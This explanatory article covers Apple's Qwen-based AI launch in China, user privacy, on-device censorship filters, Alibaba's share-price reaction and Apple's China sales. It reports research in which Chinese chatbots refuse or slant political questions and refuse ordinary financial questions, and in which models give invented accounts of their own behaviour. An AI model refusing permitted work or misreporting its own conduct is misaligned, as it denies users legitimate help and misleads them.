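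| Devices with Apple Intelligence | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Watch, Vision Pro | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Watch, Vision Pro | iPhone only |

Apple says regulation is keeping Siri AI out of mainland China, and language is probably not the obstacle. According to 爱范儿, the test version of iOS 27.3 for other markets already supports Siri AI in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Apple would still have to adapt it to mainland usage.

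### Has the public release happened?

As of 7 December 2026, developers had the release candidate of iOS 27.3, but Apple had not released it to the public. Apple issued the first developer beta on 4 November and a second by 16 November, according to a news item alongside MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27 Beta 3* (2026).

Until the release, users in China who want the features have to install beta software. To get the developer beta, they register with Apple as developers and select it under Software Update in the phone's settings. 爱范儿 advised anyone with only one phone to wait for the finished version because the first beta had bugs.

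## What happens to users' data, and what content is filtered?

iPhones in China prompt users for permission before sending a request to Qwen, and Alibaba has promised not to train its models on the requests or the answers. The promises do not cover how long Alibaba keeps the data or when it would give them to the authorities. Apple must also filter its own models' output, and it apparently does so on the phone with software from a Chinese company. In tests outside Apple's software, Qwen has refused some questions about Chinese politics and answered others with the government's account.

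### What do Apple and Alibaba promise?

Apple's main promise is that the phone will ask before it sends anything to Qwen, and the companies say users stay in control of what they share. Alibaba says it will not train its models on requests or responses from the integration, China Daily reported on 31 October.

The permission prompt keeps people from sending something by accident, but it does not affect what happens to a document after they agree. A user who asks Qwen to explain a hospital letter sends the letter, with any names and diagnoses in it, to a server that Alibaba probably runs.

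Alibaba's promise covers only training. It would not prevent the company from storing requests from iPhones, letting employees read them when investigating misuse, or using them to choose advertisements, though there is no sign that it plans to advertise this way. Alibaba will have to store at least some requests, because the Interim Measures require providers to keep records of illegal use and report it.

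In the test version, tapping Search in Visual Intelligence sends the picture to Baidu, and Alibaba's promise does not bind Baidu. Siri can also open the separate Qwen app. The app's own terms probably cover what users type there, because Alibaba limited its promise to the integration with Apple.

### How do the terms compare with ChatGPT's?

Outside China, people can use the ChatGPT extension without an account. When Apple introduced the extension in 2024, it said it would hide these users' IP addresses, which can reveal their approximate location, and that OpenAI would not store their requests or train on them. If users sign in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary terms apply instead.

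| | ChatGPT extension, without an account | ChatGPT extension, signed in | Qwen extension in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before sending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on requests | No | Depends on the user's settings | No, according to Alibaba |
| Storage of requests | No, unless the law requires it | Under OpenAI's ordinary terms | No promise reported |
| Hidden IP address | Yes | No such promise | No promise reported |

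ChatGPT users can avoid signing in, but Qwen users apparently need either a Qwen account or Sign in with Apple, according to MacDailyNews. For people who sign in, the two services differ little, though Alibaba's promise on training is stricter.

An account in China can often be traced to the user's real name. According to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), Chinese chatbots commonly verify new users by text message and may accept only mainland phone numbers, which are linked to identity cards. Sign in with Apple may be more private because it normally lets users hide their email address from the other company, but it is unclear whether Qwen still asks these users for a phone number.

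In its August guide for Macs, which it later withdrew, Apple mentioned the need for a Qwen account. Lovejoy took this as a significant clue that users in China would get weaker privacy protection. That was reasonable, although the terms may not have been final. After the withdrawal, Apple's customer service told Chinese media that the feature had not launched, according to TechNode's *Apple says mainland China has not launched Qwen integration* (2026).

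Lovejoy compared Qwen with Gemini, not ChatGPT. Google's models for Siri AI run on Apple's servers or on Google servers dedicated to Apple, under requirements meant to keep both companies from seeing what users ask. Nobody has described a similar arrangement for Qwen, so users in China have to trust what Alibaba says.

### What could the Chinese authorities obtain?

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations must cooperate when the police or state security authorities collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Officials must first complete "strict approval procedures", but the approval comes from the state's own agencies, not an independent court.

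In its July digest, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) relayed a report that Chinese apps collect sensitive personal data that companies must hand over on request. The laws are slightly more qualified, but the difference matters little in practice for Qwen users because Alibaba is a Chinese company and could hardly refuse.

But the authorities can only obtain data that someone holds. Clean Up and Live Translation run on the phone, and a test version of iOS 27 contained text stating that requests would not go to Apple or to the Chinese company that supplies the filter. According to the same text, which TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) summarised in August, Apple would collect information anonymously and share it in aggregate. It is unclear what this information is or who would receive it.

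The national standard requires safety logs, which may be a weak point for users' privacy. The phone must be able to either upload or export them, and Apple's text is more consistent with exporting. If Apple chose exporting, a police officer with access to a user's unlocked phone might be able to read the logs, although nobody has reported what they contain.

Apple has faced the same problem with iCloud. In February 2018 it moved its mainland Chinese users' iCloud data to China and had Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by Guizhou's provincial government, run the service. Apple also moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China, so Chinese authorities no longer had to go through American courts to demand data. Apple said it kept control of the keys and had created no back doors. It has less control with Qwen because it passes users' requests to another company.

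### Where does the filter sit, and who maintains it?

Apple has not described the filter. The evidence for it is a February 2025 Bloomberg report of a planned Alibaba layer over Apple's own models, and a mention of a "security mechanism" in the August test version of iOS 27.

| Detail | Source | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The filter runs on the phone | TechNode, from Apple's test software | Fairly firm, and the national standard requires one |
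| It screens Apple's own models | BGR, relaying Bloomberg | Likely, for the same reason |
| Alibaba supplies and maintains it | BGR, relaying Bloomberg | Plausible, but Apple's test software names no company |
| It downloads and updates automatically | TechNode, from Apple's test software | Fairly firm |
| The government can request changes through Alibaba | iDownloadBlog, relaying the South China Morning Post | Unconfirmed, from unnamed sources |
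| It stays active when the owner travels abroad | MacDailyNews, without a source | Uncertain, though BGR also ties the rules to phones bought in China |

If a user asks Writing Tools to summarise an article about a protest, Apple's model writes the summary, and the filter probably compares it with a list of forbidden terms before the phone displays it. Nobody has published what the user sees if there is a match. The standard requires the phone to check generated content, so the filter may not affect what people type themselves. They could then still write about the protest, but not with help from Writing Tools.

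Requests to Qwen probably pass through more filters on Alibaba's servers. It is unclear whether the filter on the phone also checks Qwen's answers.

Because the filter updates automatically, its supplier can presumably add a forbidden term within days, without a new version of iOS. Improvements to the AI models take longer because Apple needs the government's approval for them, so the features could become more restricted faster than they improve.

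Storing the filter on the phone may let outside researchers extract and study it. According to Ablove and colleagues, an earlier team did similar work on TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, which did most of its keyword filtering on the user's computer. Apple's encryption could make such work much harder.

### What have tests of Qwen and other Chinese models found?

Chinese chatbots can censor by refusing to answer or by answering evasively. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of how models discuss Taiwan, calls these "hard" and "soft" censorship. Unlike a refusal, an answer that leaves something out may escape the user's notice.

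**Blocking by the service.** In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues measured the filters that companies place around their models by asking five Chinese chatbots 80 sensitive questions through their ordinary websites. They asked in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each question five times. They could tell a block by the service from a refusal by the model by reading the traffic between the browser and the server.

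| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | 8% |

*Share of the 80 questions that each service blocked at least once.*

Qwen blocked far fewer questions than Baidu, Apple's first choice of partner. But these figures exclude questions that the model itself refused or answered misleadingly, so a low figure does not mean a service is lightly censored. Doubao's model, for example, could be more cautious and so need less filtering.

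Most of Qwen's blocks came before the model had answered. In other cases, the filter stopped an answer halfway. This kind of filter evidently cannot distinguish a basic fact from criticism. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping and the server sent the answer to the browser, but the website then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

Switching to English did not reliably reduce filtering. In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, which it usually answered in full in Chinese. The China Media Project, a research group, found a similar pattern when it asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a threat to national security. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages public opinion, while the English answer used phrases similar to those of China's foreign ministry,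 according to Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*. One question is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the blocking results.

**Refusals by the model.** *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found the largest gap between Chinese and American models, but it did not test Qwen. The study put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time.

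Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so lower capability alone probably doesn't explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, also dates from before the Interim Measures took effect. But the study compares existing models, so it cannot prove the cause, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

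In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese and other models political requests that differed only in setting. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request set in China than the same request set abroad or in a fictional place, a difference that general caution about politics cannot explain.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether a request supported or criticised the government, and whether it would help people organise. The Chinese models reacted more strongly to organising than to criticism, even when the request was for peaceful action in support of the government. Research on Chinese social media has found that human censors have the same priority. The models also refused some requests for criticism that would not help anyone organise.

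Most users will rarely run into these limits. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that in the summer of 2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese on a broad range of social issues, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. The high refusal rates come from questions researchers chose because they were sensitive.

Filters can still interfere with ordinary work. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) counted only 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts with Chinese models, but an iPhone owner who asks Qwen about a Chinese company's annual report could have the same problem.

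**Slanted answers.** Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, according to research covered in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2 October 2026). Earlier that year, Qwen3 described guidelines for keeping its answers about China's reputation positive when the China Media Project prompted it to, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the answers themselves, because language models often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

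### Arete-27B, a retrained Qwen

Nous Research, an American AI company, tried to remove the slant. In November 2026 it released Arete-27B, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B retrained, in its words, to "reinforce Western values". The company reported in *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) that the share of answers containing Chinese state propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%.

The test consisted of 803 prompts on seven subjects, including democracy, surveillance and freedom of expression, with facts from English-language laws, news and research reports. Another AI model, Grok 4.7, graded the answers without being told which model had written them. An answer counted as propaganda if it presented the Chinese state's account as its own, and Grok had to quote the phrase that did so. By this measure, about 177 of the original model's answers contained propaganda, compared with about seven of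 Arete's.

Two other Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 15% and 16%. Western models such as Mistral Large 4 and Google's Gemma 4 scored below 1%.

Nous Research designed both the retraining and the test, and it had a product to promote. It removed training prompts that overlapped with the test and published all the questions, so others can check the result. But the test checks only for the Chinese government's line, so a model with a low score is not necessarily neutral. Nous Research was not aiming for neutrality.

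The answers improved more in tone than in substance. Qwen's score for including the required facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 5, still well below Mistral's 3.65. Retraining apparently did more to reduce Qwen's endorsement of the official account than to add the facts that account omits.

The retraining used 52.8 million tokens of text, according to Razzaq (2026) on the technology news site MarkTechPost. Developers use trillions to train a model from scratch, so a company with access to the weights can change this behaviour with relatively little training. But Apple could not offer the retrained model in China, because a model has to refuse nearly all of a set of forbidden questions to pass the official tests.

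### Do these results apply to Apple's service?

They apply only in part, and more to the Qwen extension than to Apple's own features. As of 7 December 2026, no one appears to have published a systematic test of how Apple's Chinese software handles political questions.

Some of the censorship is in the models themselves. A downloaded model doesn't run on a company's server, so its answers show only what the developer trained into it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) links a pattern of activity inside Qwen3, also present in downloaded copies, to agreement with the Chinese government.

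What gets filtered also depends on how the user reaches the model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the financial questions as "high risk" when researchers used Moonshot's own interface, but answered all of them through an intermediary. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 differed from other models on China-related topics in its standard version, but not in a version hosted by Amazon.

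Qwen on the iPhone is likely to be at least as restricted as the downloadable models, because Alibaba has to follow Chinese rules and can add its own filters. The exact rates will differ because Apple's features reportedly use several Qwen models, and Apple or Alibaba may give them special instructions.

Filtering in Apple's own model is harder to judge. Apple reportedly trained the model with Alibaba's support, and if that included training it on Qwen's answers, it may have learned Qwen's refusals too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers picked up some of its censorship. Apple's model mostly rewrites and summarises what users give it, so a test made of political questions would miss much of any censorship. A more useful test would be to have it summarise a news report about Tiananmen Square and check what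 the summary leaves out.

Testers could investigate why a question is refused by putting it to Siri's Qwen extension, the Qwen app and a downloaded Qwen model. If only the first two refused, the cause would probably be a filter. Separating the causes further is difficult without access to the weights, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out about closed systems in general.

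### Is Apple helping to build censorship?

Critics of China's AI rules object that the government treats political conformity as part of AI safety. HRIC warns that China's growing influence could make this normal elsewhere. In July, HRIC tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the events of 4 June 1989 but readily assessed Donald Trump. HRIC mainly criticizes the Chinese authorities, though it lists Apple's approval among the month's developments and notes that Baidu already complies with the censorship rules.

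A further objection to Apple's role is that an American company is putting a filter into a personal device, in tools that people use for private messages and notes. Liu and colleagues explain that older censorship removes posts people have written on social media, while restrictions on an AI model also affect drafting, translating and organising. Refusals are also harder for outsiders to count than deleted posts, because only the user sees them. If the government can request changes through Alibaba, Apple will also be distributing restrictions that it did not choose and may not know in detail.

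Apple's defenders can reply that the company has no legal way to offer an unfiltered version. Techlicious noted in July that no generative AI product may operate in China without registration. If Apple stayed out, its customers could use the Qwen app or buy a phone from Huawei or Oppo, whose AI services must follow the same rules. Apple at least makes Qwen optional and processes many requests on the phone.

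An American chatbot would also have had this problem. According to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. HRIC also cites a Meta Oversight Board study in which ten leading models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones.

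This reply is convincing about the effect on Chinese users, who would gain little freedom if Apple withdrew, but less so about Apple's own responsibility. A company could defend almost any form of censorship by saying that a competitor would do it instead. Having no service was also not a great hardship, since iPhone owners in China managed without Apple Intelligence for two years and had other chatbots.

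Apple probably has more freedom over what it discloses about the filter than over the filter itself. It could name the company that supplies the filter, tell users when the phone has blocked an answer, and publish how often this happens. If Chinese law prevents any of this, Apple could say so.

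## How did the stock market react?

Alibaba's New York-listed shares closed 4.79% higher on 15 July 2026, adding about $12.9 billion to the company's market value. Much of that gain probably had little to do with Apple, because shares in Chinese companies rose generally that day. Alibaba gained about $5 billion more than it would have by rising at the same rate as those shares, but it had lost this extra gain by the next day's close.

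### Why the reported figures differ

Alibaba's shares trade in both Hong Kong and New York. In New York they take the form of American depositary shares, each of which represents eight ordinary shares. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) appeared at 4:45 pm Hong Kong time, after trading there had ended and almost five hours before New York opened. Journalists therefore wrote about the reaction while it was still going on, and their figures come from different times of day:

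- Before the New York market opened, the shares rose 5.9% to $118.94, according to 香港商報's *阿里美股盤前升6% 千問傳集成至Apple智能* (2026), whose headline rounds this to 6%. The figure of about 4% that Tolomia reported is also from before the opening. TNW gave 3.7% without a time and rounded it to 4% in the headline.
- Half an hour after the opening, the shares were up more than 7%, according to 第一财经's *纳斯达克中国金龙指数涨超3%* (2026).
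- At the close they were up 4.79% at $117.70, according to 财闻's *苹果AI国行合作落地，巨头迎价值重估！百度、阿里巴巴集体拉升* (2026). Some reports have 4.78%, a difference of about one cent per share.
- A week later, Simply Wall St's *Alibaba Group Holding (BABA) Is Up 5.0% After Apple Selects Qwen* (2026) gave a figure that does not match that day's close and probably covers a longer period.

The closing figure is the best one to use, because trading is thin before the market opens and a few orders can move the price a lot.

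At $117.70 per share, Alibaba was worth $282.1 billion, about $12.9 billion more than at the previous close. That gain is calculated from a rise of $5.38 per share, from about $112.32, and the roughly 2.4 billion depositary shares implied by the market value. At the day's high, the gain had been almost $19 billion.

Apple's shares also rose, by 4.03% to $327.54, according to *Apple Intelligence Approved in China via Alibaba's Qwen AI* (Park, 2026). Apple ended the day at a record high, with a market value of over $4.7 trillion. It had gained roughly $180 billion, about 14 times as much as Alibaba. Baidu, which had also confirmed that it was working with Apple, rose only 1.59%.

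### How much of the rise was due to the news?

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the company in question. Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a piece of news from these general movements. They first estimate how the share would have moved without the news, then subtract this from its actual movement. The difference is the abnormal return:

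abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually follows the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from past prices, often using about a year of data.

A rough version with an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1, both assumptions, is enough to show the problem. It needs only the day's index movements, which 中金在线's *全球市场：美股三大指数收涨 存储概念股逆市大跌 苹果涨超4%创历史新高* (2026) lists:

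| Index | Index rise | Alibaba's abnormal return | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | 0.38% | 4.41% | $11.9 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite (companies listed on Nasdaq) | 0.62% | 4.17% | $11.2 billion |
| Nasdaq Golden Dragon China (Chinese companies listed in the US) | 2.92% | 1.87% | $5.0 billion |

Measuring Alibaba's gain against a Chinese index instead of an American one more than halves the result. The Chinese index is the better choice because Chinese shares did much better than American ones that day, probably for reasons that also lifted Alibaba. Tencent, which has no known part in Apple's plans, rose almost 5% in New York, and the retail chain Miniso rose more than 9%.

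The Chinese index includes Alibaba, so subtracting the index's return removes a little of the reaction being measured. If Alibaba made up a tenth of the index, the other companies rose about 2.7% and the abnormal return would be 2.1% instead of 1.9%. The CAC's list may also have raised the prices of other Chinese technology companies, in which case the method subtracts too much. But if Alibaba usually moves 1.3 times as much as the index (a beta of 1.3), the abnormal return falls to 1.0%, or $2.7 billion.

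Alibaba lost its lead on 16 July, when it slipped 0.17% in New York while the Chinese index gained another 1.79%, according to 第一财经's *热门中概股多数上涨，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨1.79%* (2026). Over the two days, Alibaba rose 4.6% and the index 4.8%. Investors may have decided they had overreacted, or unrelated news may have lifted the other companies' shares on the second day.

Alibaba's shares had already risen 2.35% in Hong Kong on 15 July, before the news. 杜 (2026), in *三大指数再度收涨，生物医药板块大涨，腾讯控股涨3.9%，MiniMax涨超13%丨港股收盘*, linked the market's general rise that day to US inflation figures and did not mention Apple. New York was closed during those hours, so part of Alibaba's 4.79% rise in New York may just have been catching up with Hong Kong.

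Hong Kong investors could first react the next day. Alibaba was up more than 4% in the morning but closed 3.09% higher, according to 中金在线's *港股收评：恒指涨1.33%！科技、汽车股走强，芯片股逆势承压* (2026). The Hang Seng index, which covers Hong Kong's largest listed companies, gained 1.33%, and the Hang Seng Tech index 1.98%. Under the same assumptions as before, the abnormal return was between 1.1% and 1.8%, or about $3 billion to $5 billion. This is close to the New York result measured against Chinese companies.

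Even these figures could be due to chance. If Alibaba's daily return typically differs from its peers' by 2 percentage points, a gap of 1.9 points is not unusual. A week earlier, on 8 July, Alibaba rose more than 11% in New York while the Chinese index rose 2.05%, according to 东方财富网's *纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨2.05% 阿里巴巴涨超11%* (2026).

By coincidence, 8 July is also the date of Apple's filing, which the CAC published a week later. A leak is conceivable, but an 11% rise would be a very large reaction to the last stage of a deal that investors had known about for 17 months.

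The same caution applies to Apple. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all rose more than 3% on 15 July without any approval in China, while makers of memory chips fell sharply. Investors seem to have moved money from hardware suppliers to the large technology platforms. Apple's gain exceeded those of the other three platforms by at most one percentage point. But one percent of Apple's market value is $45 billion, so if the approval accounted for even a quarter of that, it was worth more to Apple's shareholders than to Alibaba's.

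Baidu rose 1.59%, less than the Chinese index, so its abnormal return was about −1.3%. Investors did not visibly reward it for working with Apple, which turned out to be reasonable given its small role.

### Other news that week

US consumer prices fell 0.4% in June, the first monthly fall since 2020, and traders cut their estimate of the chance of a July interest rate rise from almost 50% to 15%, as 杜 reported. Lower interest rates generally make shares more attractive, so the inflation figures mattered for every share. An event study removes most of this effect because the index moves too.

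Other news about Alibaba could also have affected its share price. The company previewed Qwen3.8-Max around the same time and described it as second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to TIKR's *Alibaba Stock Jumps After Company Previews Powerful New AI Model*, Alibaba had not published independent test results to support this, but it let customers try the model at a tenth of the normal price and promised to release the weights.

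TIKR's headline attributes the rise in Alibaba's shares to the new model and Simply Wall St's attributes it to Apple, but both articles mention both events. A figure that covers several days, as the 5.0% probably does, therefore cannot show how much the Apple deal alone moved the shares. There was also bad news, as TNW noted that American lawmakers were considering how to stop US companies from adopting Chinese models.

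### How much was already in the price?

Investors had known about Apple's deal with Alibaba since February 2025, although CNBC's headline on 15 July, *Alibaba stock rises after Apple inks deal to use Qwen AI models*, makes it sound new. Share prices react only to what investors did not already expect.

An event study measures only how much news changed investors' expectations, which can be much less than the full value of a deal. Suppose the partnership would be worth $10 billion to Alibaba, and investors think it has a 60% chance of going ahead. The share price then already includes $6 billion for it. If the regulator's approval raises the chance to 90%, the company's value rises by only another $3 billion. With the same change in probability, a $5 billion rise would imply a deal worth about $17 billion.

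The larger reaction came in 2025. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 8% to HK$113.30 on 12 February, according to CGTN (2025), after The Information reported the partnership. Alibaba had about as many shares then as in 2026, so the rise added roughly $20 billion to its market value. Some accounts wrongly attribute the rise to confirmation of the partnership by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, which came the next day. His confirmation then helped take the shares to a three-year high, according to Brand Spur's *Alibaba To Partner With Apple On AI Features* (2025).

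Some of that rise had other causes. DeepSeek's success had just made investors enthusiastic about Chinese AI, and Fortune's *Alibaba shares surge to highest since 2022 on AI rally* (2025) called the Apple report "another shot in the arm" for shares that were already rising.

Investors also learned more from the 2025 report than from the 2026 approval. They learned in 2025 that Apple, a famously demanding customer, had compared several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba. This was a good sign for Qwen's quality and Alibaba's chances with other customers, whether or not Apple ever launched anything in China. The July 2026 approval mainly showed that the launch was closer.

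Alibaba's shares had also fallen in May 2025 on reports that Washington was examining the deal, which suggests that investors placed some value on it.

Apple's announcement of its Chinese launch contained even less news for investors. It came on Saturday 31 October 2026, when both stock markets were closed, so prices could not respond until Monday 2 November. Investors already knew about the CAC's filing and the permits for Qwen, so only the December date and the terms of use were new. Some of this was arguably disappointing for Alibaba, because Qwen turned out to be only an optional extension.

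### Who pays whom?

Xinhua's report on the October announcement, *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026), described what Qwen would do but mentioned no price.

Apple's other partnerships suggest three possible payment arrangements. Apple could pay Alibaba, as it reportedly agreed to pay Baidu in 2024. The two companies could exchange no money, as is reportedly the case with OpenAI. Or Alibaba could pay Apple for access to its customers, as Google does to be the default search engine in Safari.

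The Qwen extension most resembles the ChatGPT extension, so an arrangement without payment seems most likely for that part. Alibaba also reportedly helped Apple train a model for China and may supply the filter that runs on the phone. A supplier would normally charge Apple for these services, so there could be one arrangement for the extension and another for the other work.

### How could Alibaba earn money from it?

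Even without a fee from Apple, Alibaba reaches people who might not otherwise have tried Qwen. Some will follow a link from Siri to the Qwen app, and Alibaba can earn money from what they buy there.

The partnership may also help Alibaba sell cloud computing, because companies choosing an AI supplier could take Apple's choice as a recommendation. Simply Wall St emphasised the link between Alibaba's cloud technology and a global consumer product. Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, went further, telling Xinhua that a top global hardware maker was for the first time using a Chinese model as its "primary system-level AI backbone" in China. That overstates Qwen's part, since most of the features run on Apple's own models, but customers may well see it as Wang does.

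Alibaba has given up one possible benefit by promising not to train on the requests. It also has to run the model, and unless Apple covers the cost, which grows with every request, a popular free service could become expensive. If 30 million people turned on the extension and each sent three requests a day, Alibaba would have to answer about 33 billion requests a year. This would cost $33 million at a tenth of a US cent per request, or $330 million at one cent. All of these numbers are assumptions.

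If investors pay $20 for every dollar of annual profit, a $5 billion gain in market value requires an extra $250 million of profit a year. Across the same hypothetical 30 million users, that is a little over $8 per user a year after costs, which seems possible if some of them start shopping through Qwen. To justify the full $12.9 billion gain, Alibaba would have to earn more than $21 per user a year, or win a good deal of business from companies impressed by the partnership.

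## Does Apple need these features to sell phones in China?

Apple has not needed these features so far. Its revenue in Greater China rose 28% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, although Apple Intelligence was unavailable in mainland China throughout. Apple might have sold more phones with the features, but Chinese makers that offered AI mostly lost ground to Apple, which suggests that price, supply and new models mattered more.

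### The case that Apple was losing sales

The case that Apple needs AI features to sell phones in China looked strong at the end of 2024. The research firm Canalys estimated that Apple's shipments in mainland China had fallen 17% that year, and the company had dropped to third place behind Vivo and Huawei. Both rivals were advertising AI features that iPhone buyers in China could not get.

The best evidence that Apple needs these features comes from Tim Cook, then its chief executive. On an earnings call in January 2025, he said that the iPhone 16 had done better, relative to the previous year, in markets with Apple Intelligence than in markets without it. Apple's revenue in Greater China had just fallen 11%.

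This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The markets with Apple Intelligence at the time were mainly English-speaking countries, where Huawei sells few phones, so the iPhone might have done better there even without the features. Cook also attributed more than half of the Chinese decline to changes in retailers' phone inventories.

After sales recovered, commentators still argued that AI could help Apple compete in China. Jing Daily's *Apple gets approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* presented the features as a bet on narrowing Huawei's lead. In November 2026, Beijing technology analyst Liu Dingding said a sharper AI strategy could help lift Apple's performance in China to new highs, according to Ma and Wang's (2026) *Apple’s China revenue jumps 21% to record high* in the state-run Global Times.

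### Eleven quarters without the features

Apple reports revenue for Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan as well as the mainland. The figures cover all its products and services, not just phones.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $16.4 billion | −8% |
| June 2024 | $14.7 billion | −7% |
| September 2024 | $15.0 billion | 0% |
| December 2024 | $18.5 billion | −11% |
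| March 2025 | $16.0 billion | −2% |
| June 2025 | $15.4 billion | +4% |
| September 2025 | $14.5 billion | −4% |
| December 2025 | $25.5 billion | +38% |
| March 2026 | $20.5 billion | +28% |
| June 2026 | about $18.8 billion | about +22% |
| September 2026 | $17.5 billion | +21% |

The June 2026 figure is calculated from the 6.8% fall in the following quarter, which comes from TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026).

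Mainland users had no Apple Intelligence in any of these quarters, yet growth ranged from −11% to +38%, so the absence of these features cannot explain such large swings. Their absence could have lowered revenue by a similar amount throughout, but one would expect that effect to grow as Chinese makers added more AI to their phones, and Apple's sales recovered instead.

Apple's revenue grew more slowly outside Greater China. The company's total revenue rose 15% in the fiscal year, to $479 billion, according to 凤凰网. Excluding Greater China, it rose about 13%, even though most customers elsewhere could use Apple Intelligence.

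The latest quarter was a record only for a September quarter, though the Global Times headline calls it a record high. Apple took in more in each of the three previous quarters. It also fell about $1.2 billion short of the $18.75 billion analysts had expected. According to Wallstreetcn, Bloomberg attributed much of the shortfall to a shortage of iPhone Duos, not to missing AI.

### What else explains the recovery?

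Apple's sales in China turned around in the December 2025 quarter, the first full quarter with the iPhone 17. In *Apple posts record quarter as Greater China sales rebound*, Song linked Apple's record results to surging iPhone demand and the rebound in China. The basic iPhone 17 had twice the storage of its predecessor but still cost 5,999 yuan in China, one yuan under the limit for a 15% state subsidy worth up to 500 yuan per phone.

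A more attractive phone that also qualified for the subsidy explains the jump better than the subsidy alone. The subsidy began in January 2025, and Apple's revenue fell that quarter.

Some sales also moved from one quarter to the next. In September 2025, revenue fell 3.6%, and Cook pointed to the delayed launch of an iPhone that works only with an eSIM, a digital SIM card, according to Capital Brief's *Apple shares swing as record sales, earnings beat offset by China miss*. ICTbusiness' *Apple Reported All-Time-High Service Revenue* reported Cook saying that some iPhone 16 and 17 models had been in short supply. Quartz instead pointed to tougher competition from Chinese flagship phones. These explanations are compatible, but a late launch and short supply delay sales, while competition can lose them permanently. The strong quarter that followed suggests that many buyers had waited.

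Comparison with that weak quarter also makes the latest growth figure look stronger. Apple's revenue for September 2026 was 21% higher than a year earlier, but only about 17% higher than two years earlier.

Memory chips became much more expensive in 2026, and phone makers raised prices or changed specifications. Chinese manufacturers planned to produce fewer phones and gave priority to models with higher margins, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 观察者网's *苹果最新财报* (2026). Apple raised prices too, but the research firm IDC found that makers of Android phones and small brands were under the most pressure, according to 金融界's *IDC：存储涨价抑制需求* (2026).

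### Who gained and who lost market share?

Mainland phone shipments fell 15.4% to 57.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to the preliminary count in IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026).

| Maker | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Change in shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 15.2% | 21.1% | +17.3% |
| Apple | 15.8% | 17.8% | −4.3% |
| Oppo | 15.9% | 15.5% | −17.6% |
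| Vivo | 17.2% | 15.3% | −24.9% |
| Xiaomi | 14.7% | 13.8% | −20.4% |
| Honor | 14.4% | 13.0% | −24.2% |

All five of Apple's rivals in the table sold phones with generative AI features, but four of them lost between 18% and 25% of their shipments, while Apple lost 4%. Apple should have done worst if those features decided what people bought. Only Huawei did better than Apple. Its AI may have helped, but similar features did not prevent the other four rivals' losses.

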